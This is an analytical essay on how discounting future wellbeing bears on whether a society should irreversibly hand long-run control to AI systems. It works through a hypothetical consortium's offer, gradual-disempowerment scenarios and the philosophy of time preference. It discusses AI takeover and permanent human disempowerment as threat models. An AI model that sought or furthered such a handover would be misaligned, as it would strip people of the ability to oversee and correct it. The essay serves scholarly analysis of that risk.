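# Discounting, future generations, and decisions to hand long-run control to AI

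## The decision to hand over control, and how welfare over time is added up

Discounting means giving a cost or a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments discount when they appraise a railway, a flood barrier or a climate policy, and economists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1920s over how much less weight, if any, later generations should get. Discounting also matters to whether a society should let AI systems run its affairs permanently in return for greater wealth or longer lives, a choice some writers on artificial intelligence now take seriously. The benefits come early, but the main drawback, the loss of people's ability to change course, lasts as long as the society does. The weight given to the far future can therefore determine whether handing over control seems worthwhile.

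Suppose consumption per person in a country grows at 2% a year, and a consortium of AI developers offers to raise that to 20% for the next thirty years. In exchange, AI systems would permanently take over the budget, the courts, defence, research and the regulation of AI itself. With continuous compounding, consumption per person would reach about 400 times its present level after thirty years, compared with 1.8 times without the deal. The 20% rate is based on *The Economics of p(doom)*, in which Growiec and Prettner (2026) think that once machines do every economically valuable task better than people, output could grow about as fast as computing capacity, historically 20–30% a year. They also expect this growth to depend on handing over control, because slow human decision-making would hold the whole economy back. If the offer is honest and nobody dies as a result of it, should the country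 accept?

### Steering, handover and disempowerment

The country would give up *human steering*, meaning people's practical ability, through their institutions, to set goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which they live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which analyses the ways AI could end or cripple civilisation, gives the account of human agency that this definition follows. Steering does not require anyone to supervise every action or understand every component of a system. Voters who cannot follow a bridge engineer's calculations still have it as long as a legislature they elect can replace the people who build bridges.

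A *handover* is a decision, or a series of decisions, that passes control to AI systems with no realistic way to take it back. Under *reversible delegation*, AI systems make decisions, but people keep a working ability to overrule them or withdraw their powers. Two countries could run the same software and get the same decisions from it for years, even though only one of them could still take back control.

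After a handover, the people of the country live in permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki use that term only when people have lost meaningful influence over the long-run direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Neither heavy dependence on machines nor a temporary loss of control is enough. People can be disempowered even if their institutions keep formal authority. For example, a parliament could still vote every year on a budget that it has no practical means of changing.

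The same analysis distinguishes disempowerment from human extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation. The difference is large when adding up welfare, because extinction ends human wellbeing, while disempowerment lets it continue, perhaps at a high level, with people no longer able to change its course. A country that took the consortium's offer could be better off by every ordinary measure in each of the next thirty years. Arguments based on the enormous loss in extinction therefore need further support before they can be applied to disempowerment.

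### One decision, or many small ones

A real country would be more likely to hand over control gradually than to accept a single offer, though a single offer is easier to analyse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a gradual handover could happen. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to take part to function. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, that need disappears, and votes and purchases lose influence too. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a firm that keeps human managers loses customers to a firm without them, and a ministry that keeps human analysts falls behind its foreign rivals. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that competition will stop individuals and companies from retaining the discretion they would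 prefer to keep.

All this can happen amid fast growth and apparent prosperity, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The gradual route thus involves much the same trade as the consortium's offer, but it happens in small steps and no one states the terms.

The handover may also begin before AI systems act on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, includes the argument that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If such teams produce work that departs from human values but still win because they are faster or more capable, important parts of the economy and culture start to drift from those values while people still hold every job.

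Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the gradual scenarios every feedback effect speeds up the loss of human control, and organised opposition never slows it. He notes that institutions and organised groups have repeatedly redirected inventions in the past, and he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself set off major social conflict. This criticism of the forecasts seems right, because it would be unusual for a society to lose control without resisting.

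But opposition prevents a handover only if it comes while people can still act on it. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because machine capabilities grow so much faster than human ones. This inference from growth rates doesn't meet the standard set by Sienicki and Sienicki, who require separate evidence that recovery would remain out of reach before a loss of control is called permanent. On the gradual route, then, it may be very hard to tell at any given time whether a country can still reverse its delegation. The consortium's offer is easier to analyze numerically because its reversibility is settled by stipulation.

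### Adding up wellbeing

A *discount factor* is the weight on one unit of something at a later date, measured in units of the same thing today. At a constant yearly rate of x, the factor after t years is e^(−xt). One unit in a hundred years is worth 0.90 now at a rate of 0.1%, 0.22 at 1.5% and 0.05 at 3%. Because the rate is in the exponent, small differences in it lead to very different weights over long periods. After five hundred years, the same three rates give weights of 0.61, 0.0006 and 0.0000003.

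To judge a whole future, economists usually compute a discounted sum of wellbeing. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, sets out the standard version. Take the wellbeing u of an average person at time t, which depends on that person's consumption c. Multiply by the number of people N alive at the time, then by the discount factor for wellbeing, and add up over all times:

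W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

The *utility discount rate*, ρ, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing itself is discounted. It is the sum of two parts, ρ = δ + h. The first, δ, is *pure time preference*, the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. Whether δ should be above zero is an old ethical dispute. The second, h, is the *hazard rate*, the yearly chance that something prevents the future from happening. If h is 0.1%, people a century from now have about a 90% chance of existing, so giving their wellbeing a weight of 0.90 involves no pure time preference.

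The economist Nicholas Stern used that same 0.1% in his review of climate change, as a yearly background risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek stress that this must be a background risk, so h should include only risk that exists whatever the decision. If the consortium's deal adds some risk of extinction, the country should count that risk against the deal. Putting it into h instead would, perversely, make the added danger look less serious, because a more dangerous deal would lead the country to give less weight to the future it endangers.

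A simple version of the offer shows how much depends on ρ. Suppose population stays constant and the thirty-year boom raises each year's wellbeing by a fixed amount above what it would otherwise be. After the boom, each year's wellbeing is one unit lower than it would otherwise be, forever, because nobody can correct the AI systems' mistakes or change goals that no longer fit. The gains and losses balance when the yearly gain equals e^(−30ρ) / (1 − e^(−30ρ)).

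| Utility discount rate ρ | Weight on wellbeing in year 100 | Share of all weight falling after year 30 | Yearly gain in the boom that offsets a yearly loss of 1 ever after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 97% | 33 |
| 1.5% | 0.22 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 41% | 0.7 |

At a 3% discount rate, the deal passes even if each year of the 30-year boom adds less wellbeing than each later year loses, forever. At 0.1%, the yearly gain has to be 33 times the yearly loss. Multiplying consumption by 400 may not be enough to achieve that, because wellbeing does not rise in proportion to consumption.

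The standard sum also leaves out considerations that matter more here than in most policy work. Greaves notes that a person's wellbeing depends on relationships, health, leisure and a sense of purpose, among other things, and that the usual model reduces all of this to a single index of consumption. That model would automatically count a handover as an improvement if it raised consumption in every future year and left the population unchanged. Losing control lowers W only if it lowers later consumption, or if the modeller has included control itself in u. A sum of wellbeing also cannot represent the view that people have a right to govern themselves that no gain in wellbeing can outweigh.

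The standard sum of welfare over time takes the number of people as given. Using it to compare futures with different numbers of people means accepting total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, however many people share it. This applies to any comparison with extinction. Assessing a handover that leaves population unchanged doesn't require accepting this view.

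### The Ramsey rule

Most policy arguments are about goods and money, which need their own discount rate. The *consumption discount rate*, r, converts goods at a later date into their equivalent in goods today. Its formula is named after Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving started the modern theory, although Beard and Kaczmarek point out that it does not appear in that paper. Greaves and *The Future, Now* (Groom, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) both derive the formula from the discounted sum.

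Suppose people today give up k units of consumption so that people in year t receive one unit. Write u′(c) for the wellbeing that one further unit brings to someone who already consumes c. The sacrifice costs k · u′(c₀) now. The benefit is u′(cₜ), which carries the weight e^(−ρt) because it comes later. (Population drops out, since one unit shared among N people gives each of them 1/N, and there are N of them.) The exchange breaks even when

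k = e^(−ρt) · u′(cₜ) / u′(c₀).

This k is the discount factor for consumption. What remains is to find how quickly u′ falls as people get richer, and the *elasticity* η measures that: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of a further unit falls by about η%. If η is constant, u′(c) is proportional to c^(−η). If consumption grows at the rate g, then cₜ = c₀ · e^(gt), and the ratio of the two u′ terms is e^(−ηgt). So k = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), and the yearly rate is

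r = ρ + ηg.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's official guidance, sets δ at 0.5%, h at 1.0%, η at 1 and g at 2%, which makes ρ 1.5% and r 3.5%. The 1.0% covers disasters that could disrupt a project, plus a small premium for economy-wide risk, and is not a forecast of extinction. At these values, consumption doubles over 35 years, so a further unit of goods does half as much good as it would today, a factor of 0.50. The weight on wellbeing itself is e^(−0.015 × 35), or 0.59. Multiplying the two gives a weight on goods of 0.29, the same as e^(−0.035 × 35). More than half of the discounting in this example comes from later people being richer.

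### Discounting money and discounting wellbeing

The term ηg is in the discount rate because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, whenever either of them lives. It implies nothing about whether later people matter less. If growth stopped, the term would be zero, and if later people were going to be poorer, it would be negative. Pure time preference, δ, by contrast, would reduce the weight on a headache in 2126 even if the sufferer were exactly as rich as a sufferer today. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney separates the ethical argument for δ from the economic argument, in which time only stands in for growth, and concludes that for climate policy a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the considerations behind either.

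HM Treasury already makes this distinction in one area, effects on health and life. It tells departments to discount these at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, leaving out ηg, because an additional year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. In year 30, an ordinary benefit gets a weight of 0.36 and a health benefit gets 0.64. By year 60, after both rates have stepped down a little, the weights are 0.15 and 0.44.

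Confusing the two rates would be a far more serious mistake with the consortium's offer. If g is 20% in the Ramsey rule and the other values stay the same, r is 21.5%. A unit of goods in year 30 then has a weight of 0.0016, which is reasonable because it would go to somebody 400 times as rich as people are now. Wellbeing in the same year has a weight of 0.64. An analyst who applied the 21.5% rate to the loss of steering would conclude that losing control after the boom hardly matters. But that rate applies to goods, not to steering, and the diminishing value of consumption does not imply that a say in the future matters hundreds of times less to rich people.

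Even for goods, the Ramsey rule would be the wrong tool here, because it holds only for small changes. Groom and colleagues explicitly assume that a project's costs and benefits are marginal relative to total consumption. A handover is a *non-marginal change*, one large enough to alter the growth path from which the discount rate is derived. If the country refuses, g is 2% and r is 3.5%, but if it accepts, r is 21.5% for thirty years. Neither rate can be used to compare the two futures, because each holds only if the country has already made the corresponding choice. The solution, which Greaves also describes for global climate policy, is to compute W directly along each path and compare the totals.

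She adds that the marginal method still has some use for large questions because, given certain assumptions about the shape of the problem, it shows whether a little more or a little less of something would improve on a given plan. That could help a country that delegates reversibly and can extend or trim the arrangement one ministry at a time, but it is not much help with an all-or-nothing offer.

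To compute W for both paths, the country needs δ and h, which determine how much weight remains after the boom, and g along each path. It also needs η, and a view on whether wellbeing has a ceiling, to convert 400 times the consumption into wellbeing. It has to estimate how likely the handover is to go badly and how badly, how far wealth can make up for the loss of control, and how likely its descendants are to want something that the AI systems will not provide. It also has to put a value on waiting, because it may be able to accept later, when it knows more, but cannot reverse a handover once it has accepted.

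## Should later wellbeing count for less because it is later?

The break-even test for the thirty-year boom can be put in a general form, with wellbeing higher by b a year for T years and lower by k a year ever after. The discounted gain is b(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ and the discounted loss is k · e^(−ρT)/ρ, so the handover passes when

e^(ρT) > 1 + k/b.

Suppose handing control to AI brings fifty years of gains, followed by a permanent loss. At a utility discount rate of 0.1%, the discounted gains exceed the discounted losses only if the yearly loss is under about 5% of the yearly gain. At 1.5%, they do so even if the yearly loss is 10% larger than the yearly gain. If the yearly loss and gain are equal, the good years must last about 690 years at the lower rate but only 46 at the higher one.

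If h is 0.1% in both cases, the whole difference comes from 1.4 percentage points of pure time preference, δ, which is close to the value the climate economist William Nordhaus has used. Most writers on δ have asked how much people today must give up for their successors, but in a handover people today gain and the losses fall on their successors. A reason that excuses a generation from making a sacrifice does not automatically excuse it for causing a loss, and several arguments for δ support only the first kind of excuse.

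### The case for equal weight

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that the date at which people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, though he allowed unequal weight where the effects of an act are uncertain, as Kian Mintz-Woo notes in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019). Later English economists criticized time preference more harshly, and Kenneth Arrow quotes three of them in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995). Ramsey thought discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed a weak imagination, Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

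The objection to counting later wellbeing for less rests on a principle that moral philosophers call universalizability. A moral judgement may treat two people differently only if they differ in some way that matters morally. Being poorer or needing something more urgently is such a difference, but being born in 2150 is not, because it doesn't make anyone less deserving or their pain less bad.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Derek Parfit tries to explain why people feel that effects in the further future matter less. Such effects are often less certain, they often fall on richer people, and money set aside now can grow until it pays for them. Each of these is a good reason for less concern, but each correlates only roughly with time. His example is an airport that would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. Early benefits can earn a return if they are reinvested, but nobody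 can reinvest the enjoyment of a view, so that reason doesn't support counting the view in year 40 for less than the view in year 1. A discount rate would hide the mistake of applying that reason to the view. Parfit adds that distance in space also correlates with many things that matter, yet no one proposes that we care n per cent less about people for each yard they are away from us. He and the economist Tyler Cowen restated the case in 1992, in *Against the Social Discount Rate*.

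The philosopher John Broome objects that discounting makes the badness of an event depend on when somebody judges it. In his example, people who lived before Caesar's wars would, if they discounted, have judged the two World Wars less bad than Caesar's, only because they were further off. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, tens of millions of deaths two thousand years away count for far less than one death now. People today find the ancient judgement absurd, and an ancient who foresaw the World Wars could have foreseen this reaction too.

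Generations also overlap, and the economist John Quiggin uses this fact to make what he considers a knockdown argument in Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012). At 3% a year, a given stage of life counts half as much for someone born 23 years later. The two people may be a mother and her daughter, both living citizens with one vote each. A government that discounts at this rate therefore weights its citizens by date of birth, which few defenders of δ would accept if someone proposed it openly.

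### How much saving equal weight would require

The main argument against δ = 0 is that it would require too much sacrifice. The reasoning comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, and Arrow restates it with an example. Output is constant and cannot be stored, and only the first generation can invest. Each unit it invests yields a small return every year forever. With no discounting and an endless future, the gains to infinitely many later generations outweigh any finite loss to the first. So however much the first generation gives up, short of its entire income, giving up more would be better.

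A once-only opportunity is artificial, so Arrow also lets every generation invest on the same terms. Capital K produces αK a year, people save a share s of that income, and what they save adds to K. Wellbeing from consumption is c^(1−η)/(1−η), with η above 1. The Ramsey rule then gives the best saving rate quickly. On the best path the return on capital equals the consumption discount rate, so α = ρ + ηg. Capital grows at sα a year, and consumption grows with it, so g = sα. Putting the two together,

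s = (1/η)(1 − ρ/α).

If the rate of pure time preference is zero, people should save 1/η of their income whatever the return, as Ramsey showed in 1928. Arrow cites estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, so people would have to save at least two-thirds of their income. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", and Ramsey admitted that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concludes that the rate of pure time preference must be positive and puts it, very tentatively, at about 1%.

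The formula does not favour that conclusion as clearly as he suggests. With a 5% return on capital, the best saving rates are:

| Elasticity η | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 13% |

Even with Arrow's 1% discount rate, people would save more than half their income when η is 1.5. Doubling η to 3 with no discounting lowers the saving rate much further. Andreas Mogensen likewise points out in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* that a more sharply curved utility function, or different assumptions about technical progress, can prevent extreme saving without any constant δ. Someone who finds a 67% saving rate too high could therefore just as well doubt the model or the value of η as accept discounting.

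Parfit replies more directly that people who find the sacrifice excessive believe no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones, and that they should apply this belief as it stands. Turning it into a discount rate leads them astray. Suppose people could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later. A discount rate may favour preventing the minor one, even though preventing the major one would require the same sacrifice. Beard and Kaczmarek think such choices are too rare to matter, because later people will usually have some chance to prevent the later catastrophe themselves. That answer does not apply to a handover, because it leaves later people without the means to put it right.

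Tarsney objects that helping today's global poor can also demand a great deal of rich people, yet people don't conclude from this that distant suffering matters less. Mintz-Woo argues that the two cases differ in scale. Rich people could end extreme poverty at little cost to themselves if they coordinated, whereas an undiscounted far future would require everyone now alive to devote their lives to it. He may be right about the scale, but that supports limiting what morality can demand, as Parfit proposed, rather than discounting later wellbeing.

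Such a limit gives the consortium's offer very little support. Arrow's savers would lose two-thirds of the income they already have, whereas a country that refuses the offer keeps its income and its 2% growth and gives up only a windfall. The argument is stronger if refusal means that people now alive will die of diseases the boom would have cured. Even then, it would show only that people need not give up their lives for their successors. A further argument would have to show that they may save themselves by making their successors worse off for ever.

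Arrow's account of where δ comes from makes the difference clearer. He imagines that each generation gives full weight to its own wellbeing and a lower, equal weight to all later generations. No generation controls the future, since it can only pass on capital and guess what the next one will do with it. Drawing on work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, Arrow notes that the outcome of this game between generations looks as if someone had discounted the whole future exponentially. But he assumes that investments are short-lived or reversible and explicitly sets irreversible ones aside. A generation that hands over control does not leave the next move to its successors, so the exponential pattern has no basis there and only the weights remain. If the present generation enjoys all fifty good years at full weight and counts everyone later at half, with h at 0.1%, the handover passes only if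 k is under 10% of b. For it to pass with k equal to b, the present generation would have to give later people about a twentieth of the weight it gives itself.

### Infinitely many generations

Koopmans's argument is one of a group of results about endless futures. These results rest on two modest conditions. *Equal treatment* requires that rearranging which generation gets which level of wellbeing leaves an outcome exactly as good. The *Pareto condition* requires that an outcome is better if some generation gains and none loses.

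Equal treatment conflicts with the Pareto condition if it applies to every rearrangement of infinitely many generations. In one possible future, the odd-numbered generations flourish and the even-numbered ones suffer. In a second, generations 2, 6, 10 and so on flourish as well. The second is better by the Pareto condition, because some generations are better off and none is worse off. But both futures contain infinitely many flourishing generations and infinitely many suffering ones, so a rearrangement turns one into the other, and equal treatment makes them equally good. Theorists avoid this conflict by applying equal treatment only to rearrangements of finitely many generations.

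In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking of endless streams of wellbeing can meet both conditions and also be continuous, which means roughly that very small changes in everybody's wellbeing never reverse a clear preference. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and proved that no formula can give every stream a numerical score while meeting both conditions. Their proof constructs a pair of streams for each real number between 0 and 1, so that each pair would need its own separate interval on the number line. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are fewer fractions than real numbers between 0 and 1. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings without scores do exist, but later work established that nobody can write one out explicitly.

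A discounted sum avoids the conflict by giving up equal treatment. Arrow regards Koopmans's version of the conflict as a "crushing answer" to those who want δ to be zero. But the theorems show only that the conditions cannot all hold, not which to give up. Mintz-Woo reports that Broome, in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, takes Koopmans's result as a reason to reject continuity. Completeness could also be rejected, since it is not obvious that every pair of infinite futures can be ranked.

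We can decide whether to hand over control without a rule that ranks every pair of futures. We can add up wellbeing year by year in each future, without discounting. Accepting leads by 50b at the end of the boom, and the lead then shrinks by k a year. If k is a twentieth of b, refusing overtakes it after 1,050 years and stays ahead for ever. A rule that prefers whichever future gets permanently ahead treats generations equally, and although it cannot rank every pair, it favours refusing here. If yearly wellbeing has an upper limit, any constant yearly chance that the future ends, however small, makes the expected total finite. The problem of infinite totals therefore arises only if the future might never end.

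### Partiality towards nearer generations

Caring more about one person than another does not imply that the second person has a lower moral status. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have to care about her most. Philosophers call his reason for favoring her *agent-relative*, because it depends on who is acting. The argument from universalizability applies only to reasons that everyone shares, so it doesn't rule out what Mogensen calls *discounting for kinship*, which gives later generations less weight because people's ties to them are weaker. The next generation includes people's children, nieces and nephews, the one after that includes their grandchildren, and the ties weaken from there. Mogensen uses "kinship" broadly, to include ties that aren't biological.

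Parfit had already considered the idea and set two limits on it. The first is that the discounting has to level off. Kinship adds to the concern that people owe everyone, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen agrees and argues that this rules out a constant annual rate such as 1.5%, which would give people five hundred years from now a weight of 1/1,710. Anyone who accepts that weight must also prefer benefiting one of "us" to giving the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers, which seems to him excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

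A discount rate that declines over time makes plans inconsistent, since people may later want to undo what they decided earlier. This is one of Broome's main objections to discounting. Mogensen replies that successive generations are different people with different loyalties, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. This is a fair defence of declining rates, but it is a problem for anyone who uses them to justify a permanent decision, because if each generation may reasonably weigh things differently, it is hard to see why the first generation's weights should bind the rest.

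Kinship also seems unable to justify a single discount rate for a whole society. A Norwegian has no closer tie to a Bangladeshi alive today than to one born in 2100, so kinship gives the Norwegian no reason to count the later person's wellbeing for less. Mogensen responds by asking what the present world community, taken as a whole, has reason to do. Suppose two women who don't know each other can save exactly two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. One of the three is the first woman's child, another is the second woman's child, and the third is unrelated to either woman. Neither woman has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the third person, but together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, everyone alive today may together have more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones. Mogensen lists risks from AI among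 the global problems for which this collective standpoint is appropriate. But a single country that accepted the consortium's offer could not appeal to this standpoint if the descendants of foreigners would also bear the losses.

A floor on the weights matters more the longer the future may last. If the kinship weight starts at 1 and falls towards Mogensen's 1/500 at 1.4% a year, with h at 0.1%, the fifty-year handover passes when k is under 106% of b, compared with 112% without a floor. Raising the floor to one-tenth lowers the limit to 30%. Keeping the floor at 1/500 but reducing h to 0.001% lowers it to 15%, because the small weight then applies to much more future. Mogensen accepts this consequence and concludes that discounting for kinship does not protect present people from very large sacrifices.

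He also thinks most of this partiality is optional. A parent may buy an expensive present instead of buying a cheap one and giving the difference to a charity for children in extreme poverty, but making the donation wouldn't be wrong either. Some partiality toward near over distant descendants may be obligatory, though much less than is permitted. Kinship could therefore at most allow a country to accept a handover, and people who prefer to put their descendants' interests above their own are free to refuse.

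Parfit's second limit is that weaker kinship does not make it easier to justify inflicting grave harm. If the American government resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, it could not justify moving them to the Indian Ocean by saying that the fallout would then kill foreigners instead of Americans. Mogensen answers that special ties clearly affect the ethics of harm. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so become much stronger if the one is your own child. He adds that a large policy changes who will be born, so everyone alive a few centuries later may owe their existence to it. On some views, the policy therefore cannot have harmed them.

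These replies give little support to a handover. The trolley case shows that a parent has more reason not to harm their own child, but it does not show that they may harm someone else's child to make their own richer, which is closer to what a handover involves. The point about identity applies to every large policy, so it would equally excuse leaving a poisoned planet behind. Mogensen himself does not claim that effects on such people's wellbeing stop mattering.

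### Nearness in time as a tie of its own

Mogensen treats nearness in time only as a proxy for kinship. Harry Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, goes further and defends what he calls *Robust Temporalism*, the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked would disarm the first.

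Lloyd explains this by what each person can still affect. At any moment, a person can influence only a certain region of the future, and can have duties only about events inside it. The woman and the residents of the first town share responsibility for many upcoming events that will already be in the past for the residents of the second town. Lloyd thinks this shared burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does. The geometry of these regions gives no reason to favour people who are nearer in space when lives are at stake, which answers the objection that discounting for time would commit him to discounting for distance.

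Ramsey's claim that people discount later wellbeing because their imagination is weak also seems less convincing here. Psychologists have found that people picture future pleasures and pains as less intense than present ones, but Lloyd sees no reason why anyone would picture 5,000 strangers today more vividly than 6,000 similar strangers in seventy years.

Even if the intuition is sound, it supports only a low rate. A δ of just 0.26% is enough for the woman to prefer saving 5,000 people now to saving 6,000 in seventy years. With another 0.1% for h, the fifty-year handover would pass only if k were under about 20% of b. Lloyd also rejects any constant rate, because it would eventually rank one life today above a billion lives later. He wants weights that level off above zero, because he thinks we owe everybody some duty to save them.

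Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that a merely possible shared burden can matter so much. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would have shared a duty of reparation that no later generation could share with them. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that it would be absurd for this mere possibility to give living people stronger claims on each other. They prefer to start from the fact that people can help later generations but not earlier ones. The situation is like that of miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that rescuers can crawl through from A to B but not back. Miners in A can get help only from rescuers in A, while miners in B can get it from rescuers in both shafts. If everyone is to receive the same care overall, rescuers in A should favour the miners in A. People today are in the position of the miners in A, since nobody later can help them.

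This appealing argument for spending more on present needs assumes that later people can look after one another. A handover removes much of that ability, unless the AI systems provide the care instead. Beard and Kaczmarek also conclude that time preference mainly weakens the duty to make the future slightly better, and has little effect on the duty to secure its existence or keep it well above subsistence. On their view, much depends on whether k is a small shortfall or most of what later people could have had.

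Of these writers, Lloyd comes closest to defending discounting for harm. He reports that most Robust Temporalists he has met think it easier to justify inflicting a distant harm than a near one. Some would also discount the duty not to kill more steeply than the duty to save, but Lloyd leaves open whether that is right. He also describes a case resembling an irreversible choice, in which a man setting up a charitable foundation knows that his wife, an archaeologist, will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. His present obligations give him some reason to write a charter that permanently commits the money to an archaeology museum, even though he will later have stronger reasons to spend it on cancer research. Lloyd thinks the man also has some reason to keep his ability to act on future obligations, and that the best charter may bind only part of the money. A generation that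 hands over control differs from this man because it binds other people in matters that would have been theirs to decide, whereas he binds himself and uses money he inherited.

### Discounting for what the choice cannot affect

Mintz-Woo defends a positive utility discount rate without claiming that later wellbeing matters less. He permits discounting for any event that lies outside the model used to compare the options and would leave them equally good if it happened. Human extinction by an asteroid is such an event when a government compares climate policies, since none of the policies would benefit anyone afterward.

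He offers a sample estimate for climate policy. He takes Stern's 0.1% a year for extinction from causes other than climate, which implies roughly a 10% chance by 2100. He adds 0.01% for settlement away from Earth and another 0.01% for survival on Earth in a form that climate policy cannot affect, such as life under domes. The total is 0.12% a year. At that rate, the fifty-year handover passes only if k is less than about 6% of b.

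In the notation used here, all of this belongs in h, or beside it, and leaves δ at zero. Parfit would still object to expressing it as a rate, since predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year. Broome would prefer to list the possible futures with their probabilities. Mintz-Woo replies that using a rate spares analysts from putting a value on extinction, because an outcome that is the same under both options cancels out. He also responds to the example of Caesar's wars by noting that somebody in antiquity could only guess whether the World Wars would happen, whereas people today know that they did, so the two judgements rest on different information. This answers the charge of inconsistency when discounting reflects uncertainty, but not when the future being discounted is certain.

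The second condition rules out more for a handover than for climate policy. Mintz-Woo counts a world transformed by AI among the events that might make climate policy irrelevant, though he gives it a negligible probability. A decision about a handover cannot treat such a world as irrelevant in the same way, because how it turns out may depend on whether people kept control. A country could properly discount for the chance that it will lose control whatever it decides, for instance because a rival's AI systems take over. But if accepting a handover makes such a takeover more likely elsewhere, the event is no longer independent of the choice. Used correctly, the principle permits causing a loss only to the extent that the loss would probably have made no difference.

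### What people actually prefer

Economists often avoid the ethical question by copying δ from private behaviour. John Leahy notes that standard models assume society should discount future consumption at the same rate as individuals do. One argument for this assumption is that a government that overrides its citizens' impatience can seem paternalistic. Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) accepts this argument for a single life. Wanting the Knicks, a New York basketball team, to win in 2022 rather than 2030 may be irrational, but so is caring about the Knicks at all, and a theory that values satisfied preferences has to count both. This argument does not apply between generations, because the person who has the preference is not the one who bears the consequences.

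So today's voters may discount the losses from a handover that they will bear themselves in old age, but their impatience does not justify discounting the losses that fall on others. Parfit adds that a vote can settle what a government should do without settling whether the majority is right, as when a majority favours an aggressive war. Pigou thought the state "should protect the interests of the future in some degree" against its citizens' discounting.

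People's private behaviour may not reveal what they think about public policy. Lloyd cites one study in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs were less impatient about policy, and another that found no correlation between private impatience and support for four policies aimed at the future.

Researchers have therefore asked the public directly. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed 3,000 households about programmes that would save lives at different dates. Shane Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, asked 401 respondents the question in several ways. Lloyd reports the detailed answers, and the last column of the table converts each one into a yearly rate.

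| Survey and question | Answer | Yearly rate implied |
|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues: how many lives saved in 25 years equal one saved today? | Median 6 | 7.2% |
| Cropper and colleagues: how many in 100 years? | Median 45 | 3.8% |
| Frederick: how many lives saved in 100 years equal 100 saved this year? | Median 324 | 1.2% |
| Frederick: 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years? | 54% chose the first | At least 0.8% for this majority |
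| Frederick: is a death from pollution next year worse than one in 100 years? | 64% said equally bad | Zero for this majority |
| Frederick: 300 lives in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations? | 80% chose the second | None |

The rates from the first survey fall as the period gets longer, which fits better with weights that level off than with a constant δ. Frederick's results depend heavily on the wording. He suspects that offering a choice between lives now and lives later leads respondents to think some discounting is expected, and that some respondents doubted the later lives would really be saved. Such doubts belong in h, so the rates in the table probably overstate δ.

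Lloyd draws the opposite conclusion from the same survey. People can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one, so the 64% are not evidence against his view. Those who spread the lives over three generations may have valued equality between generations more than nearness. He concludes that the survey on balance favours time discounting, but warns against relying on a single study. His distinction between how bad a death is and how strong the duty to prevent it is seems sound, but it also limits what he can infer from the other answers. Respondents who preferred the programme that saves more people now could have been judging either.

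At Frederick's median of 324, the fifty-year handover would be acceptable even with a permanent loss of up to 80% of the temporary gain. At Cropper and colleagues' median of 45, the acceptable loss would rise to nearly six times the gain. But both medians come from questions about how many people to save and when. Nobody asked respondents how many later deaths they would be willing to cause for benefits now, or whether they would take away later people's power to decide such things for themselves.

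## What the climate dispute over discount rates established

Surveys of the public put δ anywhere from zero to several per cent a year, but governments setting climate policy have had to choose a number. The best-known argument over that number began in 2006, when Nicholas Stern published *The Economics of Climate Change*, a report to the British government usually called the Stern Review. He estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world consumption every year, now and forever, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1% of world output a year. William Nordhaus replied in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). Using broadly similar science, he recommended a much lower carbon price that would rise slowly over the century.

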